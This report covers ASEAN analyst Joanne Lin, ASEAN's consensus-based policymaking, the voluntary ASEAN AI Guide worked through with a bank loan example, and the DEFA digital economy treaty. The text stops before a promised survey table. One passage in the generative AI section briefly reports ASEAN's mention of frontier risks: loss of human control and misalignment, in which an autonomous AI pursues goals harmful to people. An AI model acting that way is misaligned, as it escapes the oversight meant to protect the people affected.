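# Joanne Lin on ASEAN digital cooperation and regional AI governance

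## Joanne Lin, her research centre and how ASEAN makes decisions

Joanne Lin is an analyst of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), an intergovernmental body that now includes all eleven Southeast Asian states. She coordinates the ASEAN Studies Centre ("the Centre") at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore that studies the region's politics, security and economies. She previously worked at the ASEAN Secretariat for about six years. Most of her commentary is about diplomacy, specifically how ASEAN handles the United States and China, the conflict in Myanmar, and the disputes in the South China Sea.

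Lin's view of ASEAN's digital and AI rules is useful because she has seen from the inside how ASEAN makes them. The process is the same one it uses for a statement on Myanmar. Ministers meet, every government has to be able to accept the text, and a small secretariat helps with what follows. Anyone trying to judge whether an ASEAN text on AI will change anything needs to understand this process. The question is timely because Singapore takes the ASEAN chair in 2027, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced in June 2026 that helping more of the region's businesses adopt AI would be a major priority, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

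### Career

Lin has more than twenty years of experience in Singapore's public sector, regional and international organisations, think tanks and NGOs, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' profile *Joanne Lin*. She served at the ASEAN Secretariat from 2015 to 2021 and headed the External Relations Division of its Political-Security Community Department. ASEAN divides its work into three "communities", for politics and security, the economy, and society and culture. Digital trade belongs to the economic community, so Lin's Secretariat post was a diplomatic job, and she comes to digital rules knowing the institution rather than the technology.

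In August 2023 Lin was Lead Researcher and Co-coordinator of the Centre, according to her colleague Kristina Fong's acknowledgements in *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (2023). She was lead researcher for political and security affairs, according to APLN's *Joanne Lin*, an undated Asia-Pacific Leadership Network profile that still lists her as co-coordinator. She held the same post on 14 May 2024, when Think China republished a commentary by Lin (2024). By the end of May 2025 she was signing as Senior Fellow and Coordinator, for instance in Lin, Martinus and Fong (2025), *Malaysia's ASEAN Chairmanship*, so she was promoted at some point in the year between.

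By March 2026 she was also a Fulbright Visiting Scholar at MIT's Center for International Studies, according to her byline on Lin and Arugay (2026), *Navigating Our Future Together*. Fulbright is the US government's academic exchange programme. The Business Times' *Joanne Lin and Aries A. Arugay*, the newspaper's page for opinion pieces the pair write together, listed the same two titles for her in mid-November 2026. She also co-writes the State of Southeast Asia survey, the Centre's yearly poll of people who follow regional affairs.

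### What ASEAN is and what its Secretariat can do

ASEAN's members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. The combined GDP of the bloc was US$3.9 trillion in 2024, a figure from Fulcrum's *Small States, Big Stakes*. (Fulcrum is the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's commentary website, where Lin publishes most of her short pieces.)

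The chair rotates among the members each year, from Malaysia in 2025 to the Philippines in 2026 and then Singapore. The chair hosts the summits, sets a theme and tries to keep the other members united, but it has no authority over them. Lin and Arugay described the chair's role in the Philippines' handling of the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand as "facilitative rather than interventionist", a description that would fit most of what an ASEAN chair does.

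The ASEAN Secretariat, in Jakarta, supports meetings and programmes. Unlike the European Commission, it does not propose laws or take member states to court. Lin and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the Secretariat has modest funding and relies heavily on ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside states with which ASEAN has formal ties, when a programme needs technical expertise. They concluded that this limits its ability to coordinate projects across borders, monitor whether members carry out what they agreed, and work with people on the ground. The weakness matters more for AI policy than for, say, tourism, because AI policy needs a good deal of technical expertise.

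### Consensus and non-interference

ASEAN decides by consensus, which means it takes a decision only when no member state objects. A government can dislike a text and still let it pass, but if it objects, the other ten cannot outvote it. The rule treats all members as equals, as Fulcrum notes, so an objection from Laos counts as much as one from Indonesia, which has by far the largest population in the bloc. When Timor-Leste joined, it gained the same power to block decisions.

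Consensus affects a text in fairly predictable ways, because the drafters have to satisfy the most reluctant government. They can soften the wording, put the hard part off to a later year, or leave each state to carry out the text as it sees fit. If none of that works, there is no text. The least productive example is the East Asia Summit, a yearly meeting that ASEAN hosts for eighteen countries including the United States, China and Russia. Lin, Martinus and Fong (2025) write in *47th ASEAN Summit* that its joint statements are "routinely watered down or stalled" by rivalry among the big powers. In October 2025 the summit issued none. Asked why, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, replied that there were disagreements but that ASEAN "should not stop engaging". Consensus is harder to reach there than within ASEAN alone, since great powers do not sit in ASEAN's own meetings.

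Non-interference is the principle that members stay out of one another's internal affairs. Lam (2024), in a briefing for the Australian parliament, lists it among ASEAN's foundational principles, with mutual respect, sovereignty and adherence to international law. It has come under the most strain over Myanmar. ASEAN adopted a peace plan for the country in 2021, called the Five-Point Consensus, and has since restricted the military authorities' representation at high-level meetings, but it has done little more. Huynh, Lin and Fong (2026), in *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test*, report that Myanmar's military-aligned parliament attacks even the peace plan as "interference". Members can still deal with Myanmar on their own terms despite ASEAN's collective position, and Huynh, Lin and Fong also warn that growing bilateral contacts could gradually normalise the new administration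 without any matching progress on its part.

Consensus governs how ASEAN reaches a decision, while non-interference limits what the decision can be about. A proposal on AI can therefore go ahead only if no government objects, and it will struggle if it looks like a way for neighbours to judge how one state uses the technology at home. Lin and colleagues saw a hint in ASEAN's 2025 security plan that this way of working "may need to adapt", though they put more weight on whether governments have the will to act than on the procedure.

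### A ministers' guide and a treaty

A non-binding instrument is a text that states agree on but that creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. ASEAN produces many of them. The most important one for this report is the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN AI Guide). The members' digital ministers endorsed it at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024, according to *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2025). Endorsement was the last formal step. No parliament had to approve the Guide, and a company or ministry that ignores it breaks no ASEAN law.

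A treaty is slower because governments must negotiate and sign it, and each state must then ratify it, or approve it under its own domestic procedure, before its duties become binding. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), whose negotiation ended in May 2026, is a treaty on digital trade and related rules. Fulcrum's *Aspiring High* describes it as the world's first region-wide legally binding instrument on the digital economy. Some earlier agreements were to come into force within 180 days of signing. Tech for Good Institute's *Substantial Conclusion, Substantial Work for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement* suggests that such a deadline may be hard to meet for DEFA because the region's digital development is uneven.

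ASEAN requires consensus for both binding and non-binding texts, so a reluctant member can block a treaty too. Binding agreements can also have little effect once they are made. Huynh and colleagues cite ASEAN's agreement on petroleum security, under which members are to share information and help one another in a supply crisis. Its first version gained limited traction. In July 2026, with fighting in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, ASEAN was calling for urgency on the revamped version, but members still had to ratify it before anyone could benefit.

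ASEAN's AI rules are voluntary partly because its members chose not to seek a binding agreement. Fong correctly predicted in 2023 that any ASEAN-wide AI policy would consist of "best practices by design", but she gave as the main reason that ASEAN has no legislature like the European Parliament. The lack of a parliament rules out a regional statute such as the EU's AI Act. It does not rule out a treaty, as DEFA shows, so the members could have tried to negotiate one on AI.

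### What Lin has written, and who writes on AI

Fulcrum's *Joanne Lin* page listed 83 articles by late 2026. The five newest deal with Donald Trump's visit to Manila for the ASEAN summit, Cambodia's dealings with Myanmar, the legal dispute over the South China Sea, the July 2026 foreign ministers' meeting and Russia's place in ASEAN diplomacy. She co-wrote four of the five. Her older pieces cover similar subjects. In a Fulcrum article, she and Sufian Jusoh assessed the first summit between ASEAN, the Gulf states and China. In *India's Rising Profile in Southeast Asia and the Test of Strategic Relevance*, Lin asks why the region's improved opinion of India remains fragile. Other institutes also call on her expertise. She was on a panel about the outcomes of the May 2025 ASEAN summit, according to RSIS's *Malaysia in the Hot Seat* (2025).

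Digital matters come up in her work from 2023 to 2026 mostly in passing, and mostly in 2025:

- A 37-page paper on Malaysia's year in the chair, Lin, Fong and Martinus (2025), *Malaysia Chairs ASEAN at a Strategic Crossroads*, expected Malaysia to steer DEFA to its conclusion and to promote digital transformation. The negotiation in fact ran on into the Philippines' year.
- On 29 May 2025, Lin and colleagues (again Martinus and Fong) named the "ethical implications of artificial intelligence, including cultural appropriation and discrimination" among the long-term challenges for ASEAN's socio-cultural community, next to ageing populations and climate change. They also noted that the new security plan covers emerging technologies.
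- On 30 October 2025 the same three authors reviewed that month's ASEAN summit. Lin and colleagues observed that two upgraded trade agreements now cover the digital economy.
- On 28 November 2025, The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN navigates critical turning points following Malaysia's chairmanship* (2025) paraphrased Lin as wanting more follow-through on ASEAN's economic frameworks, with sectoral road maps, funding and private-sector involvement. The need was pressing, on this account, because ASEAN sits between competing global technology ecosystems.

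The last item is the only one of the four in which Lin speaks without co-authors, but it needs some care because it is second-hand and the newspaper produced the article with Malaysia's foreign ministry. The frameworks in question were a task force on geo-economics and an industrial strategy, neither of which is an AI instrument.

The October review offers seven takeaways from the summit, but none of them mentions the regional AI safety network. Leaders issued a declaration setting up the network at that summit on 26 October, which ASEAN (2025) published as the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Lin's 2026 articles on the Philippine chairmanship and the July foreign ministers' meeting do not discuss AI or digital rules either. Her May 2026 commentary with Martinus, listed in NUS Centre for International Law's *ASEAN News 202605* (2026), discusses that year's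 State of Southeast Asia survey. According to MIT's summary of Lin's *Southeast Asia*, its subject was how respondents regard the major powers and "plurilateralism", meaning cooperation among smaller groups of willing states.

Very little of Lin's signed work is about AI, and she does not appear to have published an article with AI as its main subject. The Centre's detailed AI papers are by Fong, who covers economic affairs there, while Martinus covers society and culture. Fong wrote *ASEAN's New Dilemma* in August 2023, before the ASEAN AI Guide existed. In June 2024 the Institute published *From Paper to Practice*, her sole-authored study of how to use the Guide. Her survey of the region's policies, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (Fong 2026), followed on 23 February 2026. She has also written at least four Fulcrum commentaries on DEFA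 and digital integration, including *Digital Literacy Vital for Enhancing ASEAN's Digital Integration Agenda* and *Digging Deeper with DEFA*, which appeared shortly before the treaty talks opened.

Because of this split, the joint pieces are weak evidence of what Lin herself thinks about AI, though she signed both and presumably agrees with them. The May 2025 sentence on AI ethics is in a passage on the socio-cultural community, which is Martinus's field, and the forecast about DEFA concerns economic integration, which is Fong's. Lin's only visible link to the Centre's detailed AI research is in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, where Fong thanks her for comments and suggestions.

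## The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

The ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 called for regional best-practice guidance on AI. ASEAN agreed in February 2023 to write the ASEAN AI Guide, and the digital ministers endorsed it a year later. Singapore led the drafting through its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to the agency's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The drafters adapted the Guide's risk questionnaire from a Singaporean one, and three of the six case studies come from Singapore. They also consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines.

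ASEAN wrote the Guide for companies and government agencies that design, develop or deploy AI, though two chapters near the end are for policymakers. The Guide distinguishes developers, who build AI systems, from deployers, who put them to use, and most of its advice is for deployers. For example, a bank that buys a credit model from a software firm is a deployer. The bank remains accountable for the model's decisions, and ASEAN suggests that its contract specify what the firm must disclose about the model.

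The Guide covers "traditional" AI, which sorts, recommends or predicts, and leaves most of the work on generative AI for later. It excludes military uses, but its stated scope, "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", does not make clear whether it covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*, Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, urged ASEAN members to start talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, particularly military systems.

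Nothing in this voluntary text changes anyone's duties under national law. Its seven principles are:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when AI plays a part in a decision and be able to get an understandable account of its reasoning.
- Fairness and equity: deployers should test for bias, so that the system does not deepen existing discrimination.
- Security and safety: deployers should assess risks before release, protect the system from attack and make sure that a human can step in.
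- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and should not manipulate them.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations should collect only the data they need, with consent or another legal basis.
- Accountability and integrity: the deployer answers for what the system does, and documents and corrects its errors.
- Robustness and reliability: the system should cope with bad input and give consistent results.

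Few people would object to these principles or learn from them alone how to run an AI system. The Guide's method for putting them into practice is more useful.

### From principles to a loan decision

The method covers four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. ASEAN mentions that a badly managed credit scoring system could perpetuate discrimination, but it does not work through the example. Suppose a bank wants a model to score home loan applicants.

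The bank first decides who is responsible for the model. ASEAN suggests a committee with members from law, technology, ethics and other fields, though a bank could use the risk committee it already has. More senior people should approve riskier systems. The nearest real example in the Guide is the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate with a banking business, where a management committee vets every AI-related process and decision. ASEAN accepts that such a committee may be too much of a burden for a small company, which can focus on managing the risks instead.

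The bank then estimates how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It considers factors such as how many people the system affects, how a bad result would affect their livelihoods, whether anyone can reverse the damage and whether the person harmed has any recourse. ASEAN gives no formula because the answer depends on the industry. For a home loan, the severity is fairly clearly high, since a wrongful refusal can cost a family a house. The likelihood depends on the model. If the bank trained it mostly on data from salaried city workers, it might repeatedly misjudge farmers.

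The Guide has three levels of human control, and the right one depends on the risk. The last column below applies them to a bank.

| Level | Who decides | ASEAN's example | Possible use in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person, who treats the system's output as advice | Predicting a patient's medical condition | Approving a home loan |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system, while a person supervises and can intervene | A car in self-driving mode with a driver at the wheel | Small changes to a credit card limit |
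| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system, with no human override | Product recommendations | Choosing which savings account to advertise |

ASEAN recommends a human in the loop where both the severity and probability of harm are high. A loan officer would therefore make the decision, and would need to understand the score well enough to disagree with it. The Guide warns of "automation bias", in which people grow so used to a system being right that they approve its output by habit. If a bank's officers never overrule the score, the system may in practice be making the decisions.

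The Guide defines its risk categories loosely. High risk means high severity "and/or" high probability, while minimal risk means that both are low. If each can only be high or low, these definitions leave no room for medium risk, yet the Guide has a medium category with lighter supervision. A bank that wanted fewer loan officers could call its model medium risk without clearly contradicting the text.

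Operations management covers the data, the model, the tests and what happens after launch. The training data should represent the people who will apply. The bank should avoid basing decisions on gender or ethnicity, but ASEAN encourages it to use both to check the results for bias. Leaving ethnicity out is not enough, because a model can still use data that correlates with it, such as postcodes. Once the model is in use, the bank should watch for "data drift", when new applicants start to differ from the people in the training data.

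By the end, the bank should have a record of:

- its risk assessment and the measures it took to reduce the risks;
- where the data came from and how staff changed them;
- how it trained, chose and tested the model;
- how the model and its users behaved after launch, including any errors.

The Guide's risk assessment template has 39 questions, 23 of them about operations. It has no pass mark, and ASEAN does not name an authority for the bank to send the form to. The records are for auditors and for cases where a customer challenges a decision.

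The bank would tell applicants that it uses AI, what it uses it for and how the score affects the decision. A rejected applicant could also get a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. ASEAN gives the example "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Applicants should be able to correct wrong personal data and request a review. If the model had decided alone, ASEAN would consider it reasonable to offer a human review. The bank could still protect its trade secrets, and it should keep its fraud-detection methods confidential so that fraudsters cannot get around them.

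### Recommendations to governments

ASEAN advises national governments to train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, promote tools that help firms follow the Guide, and teach the public about AI's risks and benefits. One of the tools is AI Verify, testing software from Singapore that checks AI systems for fairness, explainability and robustness. These measures are all forms of encouragement, and none involves licensing, inspecting or penalising anyone.

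At the regional level, the Guide proposes a working group on AI governance, an adaptation of the Guide to generative AI, and a compendium of examples of organisations using it. The working group dates from March 2024, a month after the Guide, and Singapore chairs it. In January 2025 the digital ministers widened its mandate to leading and coordinating ASEAN's AI initiatives, and by September 2025 it had met five times. That month, IMDA listed the original Guide and the generative AI extension as the group's projects, but did not list a compendium.

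### Generative AI and the Roadmap

ASEAN (2025) published the extension, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, in January. The first Guide is mainly for organisations such as banks and hospitals. The extension is for policymakers working at the ASEAN level, and its recommendations expressly exclude national governments. It covers six risks that the first Guide had already named: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias.

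Its recommendations cover nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. They are soft recommendations, listed under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". Under accountability, for example, ASEAN could hold forums that might lead to a voluntary framework for dividing responsibility among model makers, cloud companies, deployers and users. The data proposals are more concrete. Members could build a common repository of data in regional languages, which would help projects such as Thailand's ThaiLLM, Vietnam's PhoGPT and Singapore's SEA-LION, which are language models for Southeast Asian users.

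The extension also has a page on "frontier" risks, including AI helping people make biological weapons, loss of human control, and misalignment, in which an autonomous AI system pursues goals that harm human interests. ASEAN placed these under "future consideration" and reported a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control. AI agents have become far more capable in the nearly two years since.

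ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2025), recalled in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that the ministers approved a second document in the same month, the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap. It sets out steps for governments up to 2030. According to OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, the Roadmap has different actions for each of three levels of policy maturity, and each government decides which level it has reached. Self-assessment suits an organisation built on non-interference, since no state has to accept a grade from its neighbours, but it also lets a government overstate its progress. The actions that ASEAN (2025) lists in the Roadmap include keeping it aligned with the Guide and with DEFA.

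It is less clear who is in charge of this work. IMDA describes the working group as the leader of ASEAN's AI initiatives, while the OECD says ASEAN's committee on science, technology and innovation is responsible for consolidating them. ASEAN (2026) says that the AI Safety Network will carry out the Roadmap. The three bodies may be able to divide the work sensibly, but the small Secretariat that Lin and her colleagues have described would have trouble keeping track of them.

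### Fong's assessment

Lin's comments on Fong's 2023 paper are her only documented contribution to the Centre's work on the Guide. The assessment that follows is Fong's.

In that 2023 paper, Fong hoped for a strategy that was "not just symbolic". She saw the main problem as the differences in members' readiness. Six of the ten members at the time had an AI strategy, and some still lacked basic laws on data protection, cybersecurity or consumer protection. She thought the Guide could provide a timeline for filling those gaps. The finished text encourages governments to make their data-protection rules more consistent but sets no deadlines.

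In her June 2024 study, Fong considered a light touch the right choice for a region whose countries have such different capacities. She saw three strengths in the Guide: it gives countries a common starting point for a technology that crosses borders, it keeps humans in control, and it treats data, staff, testing and company culture as parts of one system. But she warned that the flexibility of a voluntary approach "could render it ineffective".

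Her practical worries were about cost, skills and readiness. Small firms pay more per employee to comply with rules than large ones, so a guide that makes AI safer could also widen the gap between them. Specialists are also scarce. In a 2024 survey she cites, 41 per cent of open privacy jobs took more than three months to fill. These figures come from data protection and related fields and do not measure the cost of following the Guide, but a firm that took all 39 questions seriously would need similar specialists.

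Singapore's government scored highest in the region on an index of AI readiness, yet only 48 per cent of Singaporean companies in a Cisco survey counted as fully or moderately prepared, against 71 per cent in Indonesia. Fong concluded that governments and businesses may be ready at different times. The Cisco figures are based on business leaders' views of their own companies, so they may partly measure confidence. The survey also covered only companies with at least 500 employees, which leaves out the small firms Fong worries about most.

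Her recommendations would add some law to the Guide without replacing it. She wanted more attention to "ex-post" rules, which give victims a remedy after harm occurs, and suggested starting with provisions on AI-generated content in existing copyright law. She acknowledged that this would work best where courts and regulators are strong, which in ASEAN mostly means the richer states. Firms could phase in the Guide's safeguards by level of risk, and grants or temporary tax breaks could help small businesses do so. She also wanted governments to watch for psychological effects, such as a loss of critical thinking among people who rely heavily on AI. She recommended that the working group pick a few priorities, starting with the most harmful uses, and set a timeline.

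By February 2026, Fong found a pattern emerging in which broad voluntary guidance supplements binding laws on subjects such as data protection. Some governments were going further. Vietnam had passed an AI law, and Thailand was drafting one. But Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no personal data protection law in force. The Guide's privacy advice depends heavily on such laws, so a bank in Phnom Penh that followed it would have less to comply with than one in Singapore. Fong also saw a high risk that existing safeguards would become outdated as the technology advanced.

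### Who has used the Guide

Fong's warning about ineffectiveness is hard to test, because firms do not have to report whether they follow the Guide, and the existing figures do not measure this. ASEAN (2024) reported in a July bulletin that 85 per cent of participants surveyed at a business event promoting the Guide said their organisation had used AI. This shows that the Guide had an audience, but not that anyone applied it. People who attend an event on AI governance are also more likely than most to use AI.

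The case studies in the Guide are no better as evidence, because they describe what organisations were doing before it came out. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up whose software predicts hospital bills, had aligned its practices with Singapore's earlier framework, for example. The cases do show that companies can do what ASEAN recommends, which partly eases the worry about cost, though several are large or well-funded.

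Governments provide better evidence. Brunei has published its own guide to AI governance and ethics, and Fong reports that it cited the ASEAN text as a key source. Brunei, a small state without an AI policy, therefore did not have to start from nothing, which is what a regional guide is supposed to achieve. Huang and Lee recommend that other governments in the region do the same, but stress that each would have to adapt the text to its own laws. Eunice Huang heads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific, and a technology company has obvious reasons to favour voluntary rules, though she wrote in a personal capacity.

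The Guide's influence is harder to find outside Brunei. The OECD counted six ASEAN members with an explicit AI strategy in December 2025, the same number Fong counted in 2023, although Brunei, Cambodia and Laos were working on theirs. The governments writing AI laws have mostly looked outside ASEAN for models. Thailand began drafting its law in 2023, before the Guide existed, using the EU's AI Act as a template, and Vietnam drew on the EU, South Korea and Japan. The Guide does not provide the legal duties or means of enforcement that legislators need.

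## The Digital Economy Framework Agreement and what the region expects of it

Ministers from all eleven ASEAN members signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026, the day before the leaders' summit opened. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, as Cepeda reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). Unlike the voluntary ASEAN AI Guide, the treaty will create legal duties once it is in force.

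It is hard to tell how many such duties there are. Singapore's trade ministry had expected the treaty's text to be released at the signing, but it was still unpublished the next day, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). The description of the treaty below therefore relies on official summaries and accounts by lawyers and journalists.

### What the treaty covers

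Each ASEAN country has its own rules on sending customer data abroad, accepting electronic documents and taking online payments. A company that operates in several countries has to follow each one's rules, as Yeo explained in *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (2026). DEFA is meant to bring these rules closer together.

When a small furniture maker in Vietnam finds a new buyer in Malaysia, the buyer wants to know that the firm exists, customs officers on both sides want paperwork, the payment has to cross a border, and the seller ends up holding the buyer's personal data. DEFA deals with each of these steps. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital identities for businesses, electronic trade documents and digital payments as possible first projects, and hoped a few would be ready when the treaty takes effect.

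The chair of ASEAN's senior economic officials said that DEFA builds on the existing ASEAN Single Window, which lets customs authorities exchange documents electronically, and on an existing regional identification number for businesses (ASEAN, 2026). The chair also listed data governance and privacy, online safety, cybersecurity, competition policy, the movement of digital workers, and "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among its subjects.

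Officials and reporters stress different parts of this list. According to 蕃新聞's summary, the Philippine state news agency's account of the signing mentions electronic waste and cooperation against online scams. Malaysia's state news agency, reporting the same speech by the Philippine trade secretary, mentioned only e-commerce, payments and data flows.

### Binding duties and promises to cooperate

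A legally binding treaty can still require little of governments. A promise not to tax software downloads from abroad clearly limits what a government can do, and anyone can check whether it complies. A promise to cooperate on cybersecurity is also a legal duty, but a yearly meeting might be enough to keep it.

The firmest rule that outsiders have identified in DEFA is a ban on import duties on cross-border digital transmissions, which Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, reported in June 2026. The ban would cover a film or software that a customer downloads from another member state. It has become more valuable because the World Trade Organization's moratorium on such duties has lapsed.

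Wired-Gov also expected, but could not confirm, limits on "unnecessary" data localisation, which means requiring companies to keep data on servers inside the country. The effect of such limits would depend on who decides what is necessary. If each government decides for itself, those that want to require local storage could probably still do so.

Much of the rest may be closer to the cybersecurity example. In *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, Tan Hsien-Li, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore who specialises in ASEAN, describes a binding treaty that sets out "extensive cooperative obligations" over the short, medium and long term. Her emphasis on cooperation deserves some weight because of her expertise.

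The treaty also lets members move at different speeds. Countries that are ready can start a specific initiative and let others join later. Gan gave the example of a few countries allowing data to flow freely in a particular sector, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. He said this lets ASEAN progress "not at the slowest member". A government can therefore also sign DEFA and stay out of some of the work for years.

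### What DEFA does about AI

Most of the official lists of what DEFA covers include AI, but none of the summaries gives the wording. Cepeda counts AI among the subjects of the treaty's "common rules". According to 蕃新聞's summary of its DEFA page, Singapore's trade ministry mentions AI only as an example of a new issue, much as the senior officials' chair does. These descriptions could refer to quite different provisions. None of the public accounts mentions banned uses, risk categories or a regulator, as they probably would if DEFA contained anything like the EU's AI Act. Most likely, the members have promised to work together on AI governance, perhaps with the ASEAN AI Guide as a reference, but confirming this would require the treaty's text.

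Other parts of the treaty could matter more to AI companies than its section on AI. A hospital in Laos would have to send patient data across a border to use a diagnostic system running in Singapore, so the rules on data flows would determine whether it can use the system.

Source code is another example. Rajah & Tann Asia's law firm briefing, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), lists it with AI and financial technology among the subjects DEFA sets out to address. Trade agreements that cover source code usually stop governments from demanding it as a condition of selling software in their market, which companies want as protection against copying. But a regulator investigating a biased credit model might have good reason to look at the code, so the exceptions in such a clause would matter a great deal for AI oversight.

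### From the first talks to the signing

ASEAN's plans for the treaty go back to the 2021 Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap. Negotiations began in September 2023. After 14 rounds, the economic ministers announced a "substantial conclusion" on 24 October 2025, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO.

In March 2026 delegates were still negotiating several articles, a Philippine trade official named Aquia told the newspaper BusinessWorld, while legal experts from the member states met to check the provisions already agreed. On 7 May, ministers meeting in Cebu told their senior officials to resolve all remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May, seven months after the announcement of a "substantial" conclusion. Public accounts do not identify the articles that caused the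 delay.

The signing took place alongside a meeting of ASEAN's economic ministers. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, called the signing the centrepiece of a day on which ministers also discussed a free trade deal with Canada and ways to pay for infrastructure.

DEFA is not yet in force. Singapore's ministry says it will take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027, and will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. But Aquia said that the treaty would first go through domestic approval in the member states, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. Both statements could be correct if, for example, the treaty takes effect on that date only for the states that have finished their procedures. No one has published the clause that would settle this.

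Some members may not be ready by May. JETRO had expected the agreement to enter into force 12 to 18 months after signing. Even after ratification, governments may have to change domestic regulations and build systems that can read one another's documents. At the signing, the Philippine trade secretary said the real task was now to turn the commitments into results.

### What the treaty could be worth

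The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that DEFA can raise trade among ASEAN members by 13 to 20 per cent. Their total trade would rise by only 3 to 4 per cent, according to the OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration*, because they trade mostly with countries outside the bloc.

The range depends mainly on how ambitious the agreement is. The lower figure is for a more modest DEFA, and the higher one is for a DEFA that removes more barriers. Both are estimates of what an agreement could do if governments carried it out, not forecasts for 2027. If members use the treaty's flexibility to put off the difficult parts, the region may take a long time to reach even the lower figure.

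The OECD also estimated that if more ASEAN members joined the WTO's Agreement on E-commerce, the gains in total trade would range from 0.3 per cent for Brunei to 6.5 per cent for Myanmar. For some members, the WTO agreement could therefore increase trade more than the regional one.

ASEAN officials say the region's digital economy will reach about US$1 trillion by 2030 on current trends and could reach US$2 trillion with DEFA. The US$1 trillion baseline comes from a 2023 study that the member states commissioned and their economic ministers endorsed, but it now looks too high. A more recent report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Singapore's ministry cited at the signing, puts the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and projects that it will pass US$1 trillion in 2035 or shortly before.

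Starting from US$368 billion, the digital economy would have to grow by about 28 per cent a year to reach US$1 trillion in 2030, and by about 53 per cent to reach US$2 trillion. It is growing by about 17 per cent in 2026. The two studies may define the digital economy differently, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a treaty that takes effect in mid-2027 is very unlikely to triple the growth rate by the end of 2030.

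### Lin and the Centre on DEFA

Lin does not appear to have published an article about DEFA. The closest is the forecast in her joint paper on Malaysia's chairmanship, which does not include a view on whether the treaty is good.

The Centre's commentary on DEFA is again mostly Fong's, and she was cautious early on. By early November 2023, about two months into the talks, she had published a Fulcrum piece whose title included the question "Ground-breaking or Ground to a Halt?" In *The DEFA Treads a Fine Line to be Successful*, Fong (2024) discussed what the treaty could do for trade in digital services, such as software or online consulting. Fulcrum's *Aspiring High* advised negotiators to base DEFA on principles and to adopt digital provisions that already existed elsewhere.

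The Centre also held a webinar on the negotiations in February 2024. ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's *Making the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) a Reality* (2024) lists the speakers as Alpana Roy, a senior Singaporean trade official; Maria Monica Wihardja, an ISEAS visiting fellow; and Hadri Sopri, who heads trade policy in the region for Amazon's cloud business. Amazon had a direct interest in the outcome because cloud companies move data between countries all the time.

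The 2026 Fulcrum article *ASEAN in 2026*, by Martinus and Indira Zahra Aridati, counts the substantial conclusion of DEFA among ASEAN's advances in 2025 but says structural limitations still hold the organisation back. It is one of several commentaries on the 2026 State of Southeast Asia survey. In another, listed in Fulcrum's *The State of Southeast Asia 2026 Survey*, Fong found that business respondents especially value stability and deeper economic integration. The survey is also the closest link between Lin's name and DEFA.

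### How the survey works

Lin is listed first among six authors on the 2026 survey report in *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages measure the respondents' opinions, not hers.

The Centre ran the survey online from 5 January to 20 February 2026, in seven languages, and 2,008 people completed it. They came from business (42.9 per cent), government (21.1 per cent), research (19.5 per cent), civil society and the media (11.2 per cent), and international organisations (5.3 per cent). The Centre used purposive sampling, which means it looked for certain kinds of people instead of sampling the population at random, and it screened respondents for knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs.

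The Centre gives every country equal weight in the regional average, regardless of its population or number of respondents, because each member has an equal say in ASEAN's decisions. Singapore had 246 respondents and Timor-Leste about 67, so one Timorese answer counts nearly four times as much as one Singaporean answer.

### More hope and more doubt

Survey respondents seemed more optimistic about DEFA in 2026 than in 2025. The share who expected a large benefit rose by 7.5 percentage points, twice the increase in the share who expected only a limited impact.

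But the two averages cover different countries, because the 2026 figure is the first to include Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest member. The last column of this table excludes Timor-Leste so that the comparison covers the same ten countries.

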